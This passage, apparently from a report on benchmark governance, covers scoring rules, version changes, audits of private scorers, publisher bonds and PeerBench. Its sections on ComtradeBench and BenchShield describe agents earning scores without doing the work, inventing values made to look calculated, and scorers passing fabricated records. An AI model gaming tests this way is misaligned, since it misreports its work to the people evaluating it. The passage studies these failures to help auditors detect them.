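Zanolini and Le compared five competitions in which participants, often with AI agents, keep improving on a published best result. One of their tests was whether measurements alone determine acceptance and payment. Three of the five competitions fail this test, and the evidence on the other two is incomplete.

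| Challenge | What participants improve | Who produces the score | What the sponsor can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| better.codes | Proofs about the security of cryptographic systems | A proof checker | Awards |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Participants, who post their own run logs | Whether to reject an entry for "discretionary reasons" |
| QSB | Speed of a defence for Bitcoin against quantum attack | The organiser, with one new run per entry | Unclear; the prize schedule is fixed |
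| Kernel challenge | Speed of the software that runs AI models on graphics chips | The organiser, which re-runs the top 25 on hidden data | Scoring |
| ECDSA.Fail | Size and cost of a quantum circuit | A program, on inputs that participants can reroll | Unclear; its paper describes no payment rule |

An exact scorer still leaves room for discretion. On better.codes, a proof checker tests whether an entry is valid, but the sponsors decide how much to pay for it. The kernel challenge has perhaps the most careful measurement of the three noisy competitions, since its organiser re-runs the leading entries on data participants have not seen. However, scoring for its $100,000 prize track is at the sponsor's discretion.

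The rules of the kernel challenge also changed while it was under way. The plan in October 2026 was to rank finalists by the median of at least three runs. The rules adopted on 3 November instead used the geometric mean of five runs, each paired with a run of the standard software, and added a review of the finalists' code by that software's maintainers.

Changing how scores are averaged can change the winner. Suppose one entry makes the software 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0 times as fast in three runs, while another makes it 1.25 times as fast every time. The first entry has the higher median, 1.30 to 1.25, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 1.25 to 1.19.

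The new rules may well be better. Paired runs cancel out changes in the machine's speed, and reviewers can catch an entry that cheats in a way the rules don't cover. Sponsors need some discretion for cases like that, but the rules for a class can specify in advance who decides and on what grounds, and require them to publish their reasons. A better scoring method can wait for the next version, unless a fault in the current one makes the results worthless.

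### One harness and one version per ranking

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the neutral harness and 99.9% with the harness that includes OpenAI's memory features. The 37-point difference came from the harness, so the two results belong to different classes.

ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare developers. Someone who plans to use the model with OpenAI's memory features may care more about the higher one. Both are useful if they are labeled, but a ranking that mixed them would partly reflect differences between harnesses. The FrontierOR Challenge also has a track where teams use their own computers and any software, and never compares that track with the main one.

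A new version of a benchmark can change a model's score, just as a new harness can. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the index and 53 on version 4.3. A newer model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would be four points ahead of Astra on that version, but would look worse to a reader who compared it with Astra's 61.

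MLPerf shows that a large benchmark can work with such restrictions. The industry group MLCommons runs it to measure the speed of machine-learning hardware and software, and publishes results in numbered rounds. In the training benchmark, a system's score is the time it takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. Entrants in the "closed" division all train the same model, so the results mainly reflect their hardware and software. Entrants in the "open" division may change the model or the training method, and MLCommons lists their results separately.

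Each round of MLCommons's benchmarks has its own version of the rules. Between versions 0.5 and 0.6, for example, MLCommons raised the accuracy target for image classification from 74.9% to 75.9%, so a system that took the same time in both rounds had to reach a higher accuracy in the second. MLCommons also replaces whole tests as they age, and releases the official random seeds for its inference benchmark only shortly before submissions are due.

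MLPerf is easier to govern than most AI benchmarks because it measures speed on public tasks and has no secret answers to protect. Its entrants are also mostly companies that can afford to rerun the tests each round. A publisher of a private test can copy MLPerf's rounds and divisions, but still needs commitments for its tasks.

### Changing a version

A class needs a procedure for changes because its tasks will have faults. The publisher can correct a spelling mistake in the documentation without a new version. Any change to the tasks, scorer, harness or limits that could alter a score needs a new version number, a dated explanation and a new commitment.

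When someone reports a fault, the publisher should look for the same kind of fault in every task, including the tasks each model solved. It should then re-score every model and publish both the old and new scores. In the opening example, a search of all 500 tasks might have found 20 more faulty tasks that only A had solved. Removing all 40 would leave A with 280 out of 460 (60.9%) and B with 290 (63.0%), so B would keep its lead.

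The class should also include a rule for when the publisher will retire a version, for example when the best score passes 95% or when reviewers find faults in more than 5% of the tasks. Without such a rule, a publisher can end a test when a favoured developer takes the lead, or keep it going until one does. Results from a retired version should stay online under that version's number.

### Linking scores across versions

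Readers will still want to know whether a new model is better than an old one that was tested on an earlier version. If only the scorer has changed, as when the publisher corrects errors in the answer keys, the publisher can re-score the answers it has saved. If the tasks have changed, it has to run some old systems on the new version.

Cruz and Aji's check with one older model shows whether a new test is harder, but not whether the difficulty increased equally for weak and strong systems. A better rule is to run at least five old systems on both versions with the same harness. These systems should come from several developers and cover a wide range of scores, and the publisher should name them before seeing their new results. Downloadable models work best because they stay fixed.

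Suppose the five systems score as follows:

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 22 |
| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 41 |
| D | 60 | 49 |
| E | 70 | 58 |
| Average | 50 | 40 |

The straight line that fits these results best is

version 2 score = 40 + 0.91 × (version 1 score − 50).

Suppose a retired model scored 64 on version 1, and a new model scores 55 on version 2. Without a link, the new model seems to be nine points worse. According to the line, the retired model would have scored about 52.7 on version 2, so the new model is probably about two points better.

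That lead is too small to be sure of. The five systems lie close to the line, but with so few, the 95% range for the retired model's score is about three points either way (49.7 to 55.7). The publisher should report the new model as "similar or slightly better" and show both original scores beside the estimate.

The line is also reliable only between 30 and 70, the range the old systems cover, which excludes a model that scored 90 on version 1. Contamination can distort the line too. If the old systems had trained on version 1's tasks, their scores on it would be too high, and version 2 would look harder than it is. If the retired model had not trained on those tasks, its estimated score would then be too low.

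ORO adjusts for differences in difficulty by comparing each agent with the rest of the field in the same race and averaging over recent races. This does not require rerunning old systems, but the comparison shifts when the field improves. If an agent scores 60 against a baseline of 50, and its rivals' improvement then raises the baseline to 55, its lead falls from 10 points to 5 even though it is as good as before. ORO also removes the bottom 65% of participants after large races, which probably raises the baseline further. The method can show which agents are currently ahead, but a publisher that wants to measure progress over several years needs some unchanged systems to compare against.

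## Auditing a private scoring oracle

A commitment can show that a publisher used the same answer key throughout a test, but that key may have contained mistakes from the start. To find them, someone other than the publisher has to audit the tasks and the scorer. An audit has seven steps: choose the auditor, draw a sample of tasks, submit answers whose correct score the auditor already knows, re-score real answers independently, report the findings, let the publisher reply, and correct the faults.

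### Choosing the auditor

An auditor has to meet the usual conditions for independence, including pay that doesn't depend on the findings. Choosing the auditor at random also makes it harder for the publisher to get a lenient one. If one of three qualified auditors is lenient, a publisher with a free choice can hire that one every time, while a random draw selects it only a third of the time. The publisher can post the list of candidates before the draw and use a randomness beacon to choose among them.

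Audit prices vary widely. In July 2026 a solo auditor asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund for $10,000 to carry out about 10 benchmark audits, or about $1,000 each. According to the appeal, the cheapest audit from the audit institute AVERI costs $300,000, about 300 times as much. The two probably involve very different amounts of work. The solo auditor checks files that publishers have already released, whereas auditing a private scorer requires negotiated access and secure handling of the tasks.

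Even an auditor with no ties to a developer can have a stake in the result. An auditor who depends on donations, for example, benefits from finding dramatic faults. The solo auditor promises to publish audits that find nothing wrong, which would help readers judge whether this incentive biases the audits.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, B of them faulty, and the auditor picks n at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − B, n) of them contain no faulty task. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

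P = 1 − C(N − B, n) / C(N, n).

With 15 faulty tasks among 300, the chance that the first task drawn is sound is 285/300. If it is, the chance that the next is also sound is 284/299, and so on down to 256/271 for the thirtieth. These 30 fractions multiply to 0.198, so checking 30 tasks finds at least one fault about 80% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 54 tasks.

| Faulty tasks among 300 | Check 30 | Check 60 | Check 100 |
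|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 71% |
| 15 | 80% | 97% | over 99% |
| 30 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an auditor checks 30 of 300 tasks and finds no faults, the benchmark could still contain up to 27 faulty tasks (at 95% confidence).

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 70%, the chance of finding one of the 15 falls from 80% to about two thirds. This is one reason to give each task to several reviewers.

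The publisher should commit to its tasks before the auditor draws the sample, so that it cannot repair only the tasks the auditor will see.

### Submitting answers with known scores

Next, the auditor prepares right, wrong and empty answers for the sampled tasks and sends them to the scorer. Some of the right answers are in an unusual form, such as "1/2" where the key has "0.5", or a repair of pylint-4551 that gives the new function a different name. The scorer is too strict if it rejects a right answer and too lenient if it accepts a wrong or empty one.

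Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, did this to their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. It asks an agent to download trade records from a simulated service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest with a short report. The scorer gave these results:

| Submission | Accuracy of the records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 1 | 0.987 |
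| Invented records with a consistent report | 0 | 0.987 |
| Empty file with a well-formed report | 0 | 0.648 |

The scorer checked whether the number of records matched the number in the agent's report, but never compared the records with the true ones. It deducted 0.398 points when the records were correct but the report contradicted them, and deducted nothing for invented records.

ComtradeBench also had a fault that these prepared answers could not reveal. Its harness handled failed downloads, fetched every page and removed duplicates, which left the model little to do. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then made the models do this work themselves and scored the records against the ground truth. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974. In a separate comparison of seven models, correcting only the scorer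 left them all tied. An auditor should therefore also run a script with no model through the harness, to measure how much of the score comes from the harness.

They also examined τ-bench, a test of agents that use software tools. Its scorer does check outcomes, but switching between its four supplied harnesses changed one model's score by as much as 0.267 and also changed the ranking.

The number of prepared answers matters as much as the number of tasks. If a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, an auditor needs to submit about 60 correct answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong rejection. In benchmarks such as SWE-bench, each task has its own tests, so the answers have to cover many tasks. The auditor should also submit them through an ordinary account, mixed with genuine entries, because a publisher that recognised them could treat them differently.

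### Re-scoring real answers

Prepared answers test only for mistakes the auditor has thought of. To find other mistakes, the auditor takes a random sample of answers that the publisher has already scored, removes the developers' names, and has at least two people grade the answers without seeing the publisher's scores.

Re-scoring answers can also reveal favouritism. Suppose reviewers re-score 100 answers from each of two developers, A and B, and find that the publisher wrongly passed six of A's answers and one of B's. If mistakes were equally likely to help either developer, A would get at least six of the seven about 6% of the time. This result justifies re-scoring more answers, but not accusing the publisher of bias.

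An auditor needs access to the scoring procedure to recompute scores. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) describes a payment system for federated learning, in which many participants help train a shared model without handing over their data. A coordinator scores each contribution, and an auditor can recompute those scores if the validation data are public or the coordinator has committed to an evaluation procedure. Otherwise, the auditor can only check that the payments match the scores. An auditor of a private benchmark without access to the scorer is in a similar position and can only check that the leaderboard matches the reported scores.

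Rerunning the models can also expose faults in the test harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports that it found several problems in Harbor, the harness it used, and contributed fixes.

### Report, reply and correction

The report should state how the auditor drew the sample, how many reviewers saw each task, how often they disagreed, and what they found. If the tasks are private, the report can describe each fault in general terms and identify the task by its published hash. Readers can check the finding when the publisher retires the task.

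The solo auditor on Manifund complains that nobody can reconstruct OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro figures from what OpenAI published. The auditor attaches a rerunnable check to each finding. These checks let another reviewer see where they disagree with the auditor, though the findings still require judgement.

Before the auditor publishes a report, the publisher should get a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to dispute the findings, because a reply can catch the auditor's mistakes. The auditor then publishes the reply with the report. The publisher should not be able to block either document, or to stop the audit by staying silent. In the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor reports that they checked the whole benchmark, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks could not be solved, and got no reply when they raised this with the maintainers.

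After the publisher has corrected the faults and re-scored every model under a new version number, the auditor should check a fresh random sample. Rechecking the original sample would only show whether the publisher repaired the tasks it already knew about.

### Three reviews and how much each one covered

OpenAI and Epoch AI have carried out three large searches for faulty tasks:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierMath |
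|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | OpenAI | Scale AI | Epoch AI |
| Reviewer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Size of the set | 500 | 731 (public tasks) | 350 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged | Not stated; an AI-assisted review came first |
| Faulty tasks | About 82 | 200 or 249 | 147 |
| Share of the set | At least 16% | At least 27% or 34% | 42% |

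OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That rate does not describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests make models fail. The share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 362 tasks are faulty, to 89%, if all of them are.

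Checking a small random sample of those 362 tasks would have narrowed this range considerably. If reviewers had checked 60 and found three faulty tasks, they could have estimated about 18 among the 362. That would make about 100 faulty tasks out of 500, or 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 26%.

About 49 of the 82 tasks had tests that required a particular implementation, as pylint-4551 did. Another 26 had tests for features that the task description left out. One of these comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a programmer had fixed three reported problems with a single change. The task description covers only one of the problems, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven had other faults.

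Three experts independently reviewed every task when OpenAI put the set together in 2024, but they did not exclude these 82. In the later review, a second team checked each fault the engineers reported. But because the review focused on failures, it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it. Investigator agents then examined each of the 286 flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task. The ag

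ents' route gave 27.4% and the engineers' review gave 34.1%, which OpenAI summarises as about 30%.

Neither group closely examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 10% of those were also faulty, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. A random check of 60 of them that found no faults would have suggested that at most about 5% of the 445 were faulty.

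The independent audit's figure of 15% to 24% covers only unsolvable tasks, while OpenAI's 30% also includes tasks that a model can solve but whose tests are so incomplete that wrong answers can pass. These tasks were 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'. Without them, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the independent range.

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, and that people would check the results. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) shows that Epoch then corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The share was 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of these problems.

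Faults on this scale can make a benchmark greatly understate a model's ability. A model that solves 60% of the sound problems but gets no credit on the faulty 42% of the benchmark scores only 35%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some of the errors may not have affected scoring. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a significant increase in measured mathematical ability on the corrected version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, adds that the rankings stayed broadly similar.

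### What the reviewers stood to gain

OpenAI had something to gain from both of its reviews, because any developer whose models have stopped improving on a test would like to show that the test is at fault. The solo auditor on Manifund claims that OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when its own models led and withdrew the recommendation when Anthropic's Fable was ahead.

That motive is plausible, but the faults appear to be real. The independent audit also found many, and anyone can check the tasks because they are public. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June. The stronger worry is selective auditing, because a developer that looks for faults only in benchmarks where its rivals lead can discredit those benchmarks even if all its claims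 are true.

Epoch had mixed incentives. Admitting errors in 42% of its problems was embarrassing, but leaving them for someone else to find would have been worse. Its sponsor, OpenAI, also had an interest in the scores. The result doesn't suggest that Epoch favoured OpenAI, since Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected leaderboard at its release. Outsiders can read only the 12 public problems, so they can't check most of the corrections themselves.

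### Auditing a sealed test

An auditor can examine a private test without making it public. The simplest arrangement is supervised access, in which the auditor reads the sampled tasks in the publisher's office or on a locked-down computer and keeps no copies. The contract can let the publisher remove task text from the report but not findings. Each additional reader could leak tasks, so the publisher may want each reviewer to see only a few. If six people review each of 30 tasks and nobody sees more than 10, the audit needs at least 18 reviewers, and a leak by any one of them exposes at most 10 tasks.

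Some checks don't require reading the tasks. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, test whether AI agents make different decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage when only a person's name changes. For their hidden tasks, they publish the number of tasks, the mix of subjects and difficulty, the rules for writing the tasks, a hash of each task and a hash of the whole file. They say a third party can use this information to confirm, without seeing a task, that the set existed before any scoring, that it has the stated mix, and that nobody has swapped it since.

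Outsiders can check the first claim if they saved a dated copy of the list. For the second, someone has to open at least a random sample of the tasks to confirm the mix, because a hash contains no usable information about a task's subject or difficulty. For the third, someone has to hash the file that the scorer uses, because the maintainers could leave the list unchanged and run different tasks.

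Morla and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not show whether the tasks are well made, so they asked one practitioner in each field to rate them. The practitioners agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. The leaderboard also marks whether the maintainers re-ran the model on hidden tasks, only recomputed the score from saved records, or did neither. Every result in the paper, including the researchers' own, has the lowest mark.

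Secure hardware offers another way to check which scorer is running. Some chips can run a program in a protected area of memory that the computer's owner cannot read. The chip hashes the program when it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key. An auditor who has reviewed the scorer can compare the signed hash with the hash of the reviewed version to confirm that the publisher is running the same program. This is usually much faster than a cryptographic proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

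### Proving which scorer ran

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular scorer produced a score without revealing the scorer or requiring special hardware. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built a system for reward models, which are AI models that grade answers during training. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the reward model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
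2. It runs the model on an answer and records the calculation as a series of small steps, such as matrix multiplications.
3. It produces a proof that every step follows from the one before and uses the committed weights. The verifier tests a claimed multiplication at random points, where a wrong result almost certainly fails.
4. It attaches the proof to the score, along with identifiers for the request, the model and the settings, so that nobody can reuse the proof for a different answer.

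The last step mattered. When the researchers changed the surrounding details in six ways for a more basic system, its proof still passed each time, but their own system rejected every change.

In tests on reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds. At those speeds, proving one AI system's scores on 500 tasks would take 7 to 29 hours, and an auditor could check all the proofs in 16 to 43 minutes. That is practical for a leaderboard, though judge models are often larger and answers longer than those tested.

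The proof has two technical gaps. It covers a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, which agreed with the original on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two answers. It also starts only after the text has been converted to numbers, so it does not show that the provider used the right text or converted it correctly.

A more basic limitation is that the proof doesn't show whether the scorer is any good. Liao and colleagues state that they do not claim the reward model is well trained or unbiased. A valid proof could show that the tests for pylint-4551 ran exactly as written, but those tests would still reject a correct repair for using the wrong function name. A valid proof could also confirm that ComtradeBench's scorer gave an empty file a score of 0.648.

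A scoring formula can also be wrong. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs on identical input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial unequal treatment. But the range of six random values is usually larger than the gap between two, even when the groups don't differ. For normally distributed noise, the average range of six values is 2.53 standard deviations and the average gap between two is 1.13, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 with no unequal treatment. A proof that the computer calculated 2.4 correctly would not have exposed this mistake, which was found because someone questioned the comparison.

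### Tools that check recorded runs

Two tools from 2026 help auditors with agents, whose answers come at the end of a long series of actions. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, use mostly saved files to check a result in four ways:

- They run the benchmark's own scorer again on the saved output.
- They trace the values in the answer back to a calculation in the run.
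- They compare the agent's claim of success with what happened.
- They repeat the task five times to see whether the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

The four checks were applied to five agent setups on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four. In some cases, the benchmark's own scorer gave zero to an output it had previously passed. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared all four checks, and unstable results were the main reason the others failed.

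The other 77% and 58% of passes may still have been deserved. A result fails the first check if the scorer cannot run offline. The repeat check measures the agent more than the scorer. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. The first check is the most useful for auditing the scorer. Tracing values is also informative, but an agent can invent a value and print it from a program so that it looks calculated.

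*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether an agent can reach the scorer or the hidden answers. Before a run, the tool searches a task's files for ways an agent could earn a score without doing the work. During the run, it records events on the host computer to determine whether the agent used one.

To test BenchShield, researchers had people label 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000 public ones. Using only the task files, the tool found 77% to 100% of the known exploits, depending on the benchmark, while an earlier scanner, BenchJack, found 23% to 94%. BenchShield was also 96% accurate in determining whether an agent had exploited a weakness, compared with 36% for a method that used only the agent's transcript. Auditors should therefore ask publishers to keep the host computer's records as well as the transcripts.

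Among the labelled runs, 69% contained at least one exploit. The collection includes runs in which researchers deliberately prompted agents to cheat, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in general.

Zheng and colleagues also found that running the scorer in a separate environment removes most of the exposure in four of their seven categories. No form of isolation helps with scorers that award a pass when a check malfunctions, or with scoring rules that don't match the purpose of the task. The tool cannot establish that a scorer measures what people intended, so an auditor still has to read the tasks.

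### Certified auditors and open challenges in database benchmarks

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that publishes benchmarks for database systems, has long required independent checks. At first it only recommended auditors. According to an undated Tech Monitor report, it made them compulsory after its chief executive, Kim Shanley, told members that lax enforcement had undermined the TPC's credibility. It also banned "benchmark specials", product features that exist only to improve a test score, and gave members 60 days to review each result.

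Under version 6.20 of the Council's rules, issued in November 2024 (TPC, 2024), a candidate auditor applies, takes a written exam of at least 15 questions with a pass mark of 85%, works as an apprentice to a certified auditor, and sits an interview. The members then vote. The Council's steering committee can waive the exam, apprenticeship and interview for people with TPC auditing experience. Members can also revoke a certification by simple majority.

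A company that wants to publish a result picks an auditor from the Council's list, negotiates the fee and pays the auditor directly. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may lose customers. However, other members can also check the result, because the company must file a report detailed enough for them to recreate it. TPC charges $500 to $2,500 per filing.

Other members, many of them competitors, can then challenge the result by naming the rule it breaks. The current rules no longer give one length for this review period, and each class of benchmark sets its own. A company cannot avoid review by withdrawing the result. A technical board examines each challenge and the full membership votes:

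- If members find that the result breaks the rules, the Council normally removes it, and the company has to stop using it in marketing.
- If they find only a minor deviation, the company has 30 days to update the result and state how much difference the deviation made.
- If nobody objects in time, the result stands, and later challenges are limited to fraud, serious violations, prices and product availability.

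The Council's procedure would need changes to work for private AI benchmarks. Its auditors check a company's result against public rules, whereas a private benchmark needs someone to check the publisher. Competitors also can't read the tasks, so they can't point to a specific fault. A publisher could instead let each developer ask the auditor to review, say, 20 randomly chosen tasks that its model failed. If the auditor found a fault, it would have to check the whole benchmark for the same fault, or the developers that complained most would gain an advantage.

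An audit also takes time. LDBC, which publishes another database benchmark, allows 6 to 10 weeks for an audit. But a publisher can have its scorer audited before developers submit any models.

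## Setting a bond for the benchmark publisher

An auditor can show that a publisher altered a score, but the publisher may still benefit if the false score was worth more to it than the trust it lost. A bond adds a financial penalty. The publisher deposits money with an independent holder before the test and loses part or all of it if someone proves a breach listed in the bond's terms. The forfeited money can reward whoever found the breach and pay for re-running the models. A bond matters most for a new company, which has little reputation to lose and could sell one false ranking and close.

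No AI benchmark publisher seems to have posted a bond, although a private contract could contain one. The available evidence comes from proposals for AI systems and from prediction markets, where people already stake money on reported results.

### Breaches that someone can prove

The terms should cover only breaches that a stranger could confirm from saved records.

| Breach | Evidence | Main difficulty |
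|---|---|---|
| The publisher changed a task after committing to it | The released file does not match the published hash | Someone must have saved the hash |
| The publisher never opened its commitment | The deadline passed without a release | None, if the terms set a date |
| A score does not follow from the committed scorer | Running the scorer again on the saved answer gives a different score | The scorer must give the same result every time |
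| The publisher leaked tasks | A message or access log shows who sent them to whom | Other people also had the tasks |

The third row is harder to apply to scorers that use an AI judge, because the judge's ratings vary. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which has a judge model rate records of agents' work from 0 to 1, found a median difference of 0.04 when the same judge rated a record twice and 0.08 when a different judge model gave the second rating, so a single mismatch of that size proves nothing.

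The average difference over many answers is more useful than a single mismatch. If the differences between two scorings are normally distributed around zero, a median absolute difference of 0.04 implies a standard deviation of about 0.06. The average over 100 independent answers would then have a standard error of about 0.006. Under the bond's terms, a single mismatch could be allowed, but an average shift of 0.02 in one developer's favour could be a breach, since chance would rarely produce it.

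Leaks are harder to trace. A publisher can give each authorised reader a copy with slightly different wording, so that if a model reproduces one version, the publisher can identify the reader who had it. But a developer whose model has taken the test has also received the questions, and could leak them and blame the publisher. It is therefore safer to define a breach as an act, such as sending task files to someone outside the access list, than as the appearance of a task somewhere it should not be.

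The terms also have to allow for honest mistakes. When Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one FrontierMath problem, it re-graded the earlier answers and disclosed that it had done so. A publisher that would lose its bond for admitting an error has a reason to hide it. The terms can exempt errors that the publisher reports and corrects before anyone files a complaint or an auditor draws a sample. After that point, the publisher may be admitting the error only to avoid the penalty.

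Choosing tasks poorly is not a provable breach. A publisher that fills a test with the kinds of problem one developer is good at hasn't changed any files or misreported any scores. Experts may agree that the test is unbalanced but disagree about how much, just as OpenAI's two groups of reviewers disagreed about how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. A publisher can make part of this provable by committing to numbers in advance. If it commits to 40% coding tasks in the specification and releases a file with 60%, anyone can show the breach by counting, provided the specification also defines a coding task.

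### How large the bond has to be

Suppose cheating is worth G to the publisher, which keeps that money even if someone catches it. With probability p, someone proves the breach, and the publisher then loses its bond B and future income F. Its expected profit from cheating is

G − p(B + F).

A publisher that cares only about money has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the minimum bond:

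B ≥ G/p − F.

For a gain of $2 million, the minimum depends heavily on the chance of proof:

| Chance of proof | Bond with no future income at stake | Bond with $1 million of future income at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 0.1 | $20 million | $19 million |

If 15 of 300 task scores were altered, recomputing 30 tasks gives about an 80% chance of proving the alteration, while recomputing two gives about a 10% chance. Checking 28 more tasks can therefore reduce the bond needed by $17.5 million.

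That is usually worthwhile, because locking up money is expensive. If the publisher could earn 8% a year elsewhere, a $20 million bond costs it $1.6 million a year and a $2.5 million bond costs $200,000. If a yearly audit, at AVERI's figure of $300,000, raised p from 0.1 to 0.8, the publisher could post the smaller bond and save $1.1 million a year after paying for the audit.

The minimum bond also falls if the terms require a publisher to forfeit its gain as well as its bond. The publisher then profits only if it isn't caught, and the condition becomes B ≥ G(1 − p)/p − F. With no future income at stake, the minimum is $500,000 at p = 0.8 and $18 million at p = 0.1. Recovering the gain helps much less when detection is unlikely, and it may be impossible if a developer paid indirectly, such as through a later contract.

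G must include everything the publisher could gain while one bond is in force. If it could sell a better ranking to five developers for $2 million each before anyone noticed, G is $10 million. The bond must also stay locked until the tasks are public and outsiders have had time to check them. Otherwise, the publisher could withdraw its deposit just before releasing the tasks.

A very large bond is a poor substitute for good evidence because it also costs honest publishers money. If there is a 1% chance each year that the judges wrongly find a breach, an honest publisher loses an average of $200,000 a year with a $20 million bond, compared with $25,000 with a $2.5 million bond.

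Nobody has measured G or p for a real benchmark. A publisher could roughly estimate G from what developers pay for training data and exclusive access, but the value of first place on a leaderboard just before a product launch is mostly guesswork.

### How PeerBench would use collateral

PeerBench, a community-run platform that Wohnig and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the most detailed plan for bonds in AI benchmarking. Besides the contributors and reviewers, it has a coordination server that assigns reviewers, keeps the pool of live tests, updates everyone's reputation and publishes the leaderboards.

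A test goes through these steps:

1. The contributor submits the test and its scoring function, and the system records a commitment to both.
2. The server schedules queries to every registered model. The contributor saves the answers and computes the scores. Each model takes each live test once.
3. The server picks at least three reviewers at random. They see small random portions of the test as images that they can't copy, compare these with the commitment and run the scoring again.
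4. Each reviewer rates the test −1, 0, 1 or 2. The test's quality is the average rating, with more weight for reviewers who have a better reputation.
5. The server converts that quality and the contributor's reputation into a weight, which determines how much the test counts on the model leaderboard.
6. As new tests arrive, the server retires old ones, starting with any whose weight is zero and then taking the oldest. It publishes each retired test with its scores, reviews and model answers, and never uses it again for scoring.

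The weight of a test is

w = max{0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)},

where ρ is the contributor's reputation, a running total of the quality of all their tests plus bonuses for verified credentials.

Suppose three reviewers with reputations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 rate a test 2, 1 and 1. Its quality is (0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 1)/2.0 = 1.45. If the contributor's reputation is 120, the test's weight is 0.7 × 1.45 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.375. On a leaderboard with only this test and another of weight 0.5, a model that solved only this one would score 1.375/1.875, or 73%.

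The formula favors established contributors. Someone with a reputation of 200 or more gets 0.6 from the second term, so a test that reviewers rate at −0.5 still has a weight of 0.25. The same test from a newcomer with no reputation would have a weight of 0. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as one possible version, open to change.

The contributor holds the models' answers, so it could replace one before scoring it, and running the scorer again would not reveal the change. A developer could expose the replacement if it kept its own signed copy of its model's answers, and a bond that covers false scores would need such copies as evidence.

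#### What the prototype does and what remains a proposal

Wohnig and colleagues say that a prototype is online and that it follows the steps above. The prototype gives priority to scoring a model as soon as someone asks, so a new model's first score is only provisional, because its developer may have seen some of the live tests when an earlier model took them. Testing many models at the same time on the same secret tasks would be fairer, and the platform aims to support this alongside immediate scoring.

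The status of the collateral is less clear. One passage lists it as a step in registration, where contributors and reviewers deposit money they can lose for misconduct. A later passage says only that participants would deposit collateral "in an ideal workflow", where the platform would take it for malicious tests or systematic departures from the consensus and use it to reward honest participants. Neither passage gives an amount, the share a participant would lose or a procedure for appeal, so it is best to treat the collateral as a proposal. The non-financial penalties are more definite. Poor tests lose weight, and the platform removes participants whose reputation falls too low.

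Even if PeerBench adopted the full plan, which requires collateral from contributors and reviewers, its publisher would have no money at stake. Yet the publisher runs the coordination server, assigns the reviewers, decides on sanctions and publishes the rankings. A publisher that copied the plan would have to add its own bond and give someone else the power to seize it.

### Rewards for people who find breaches

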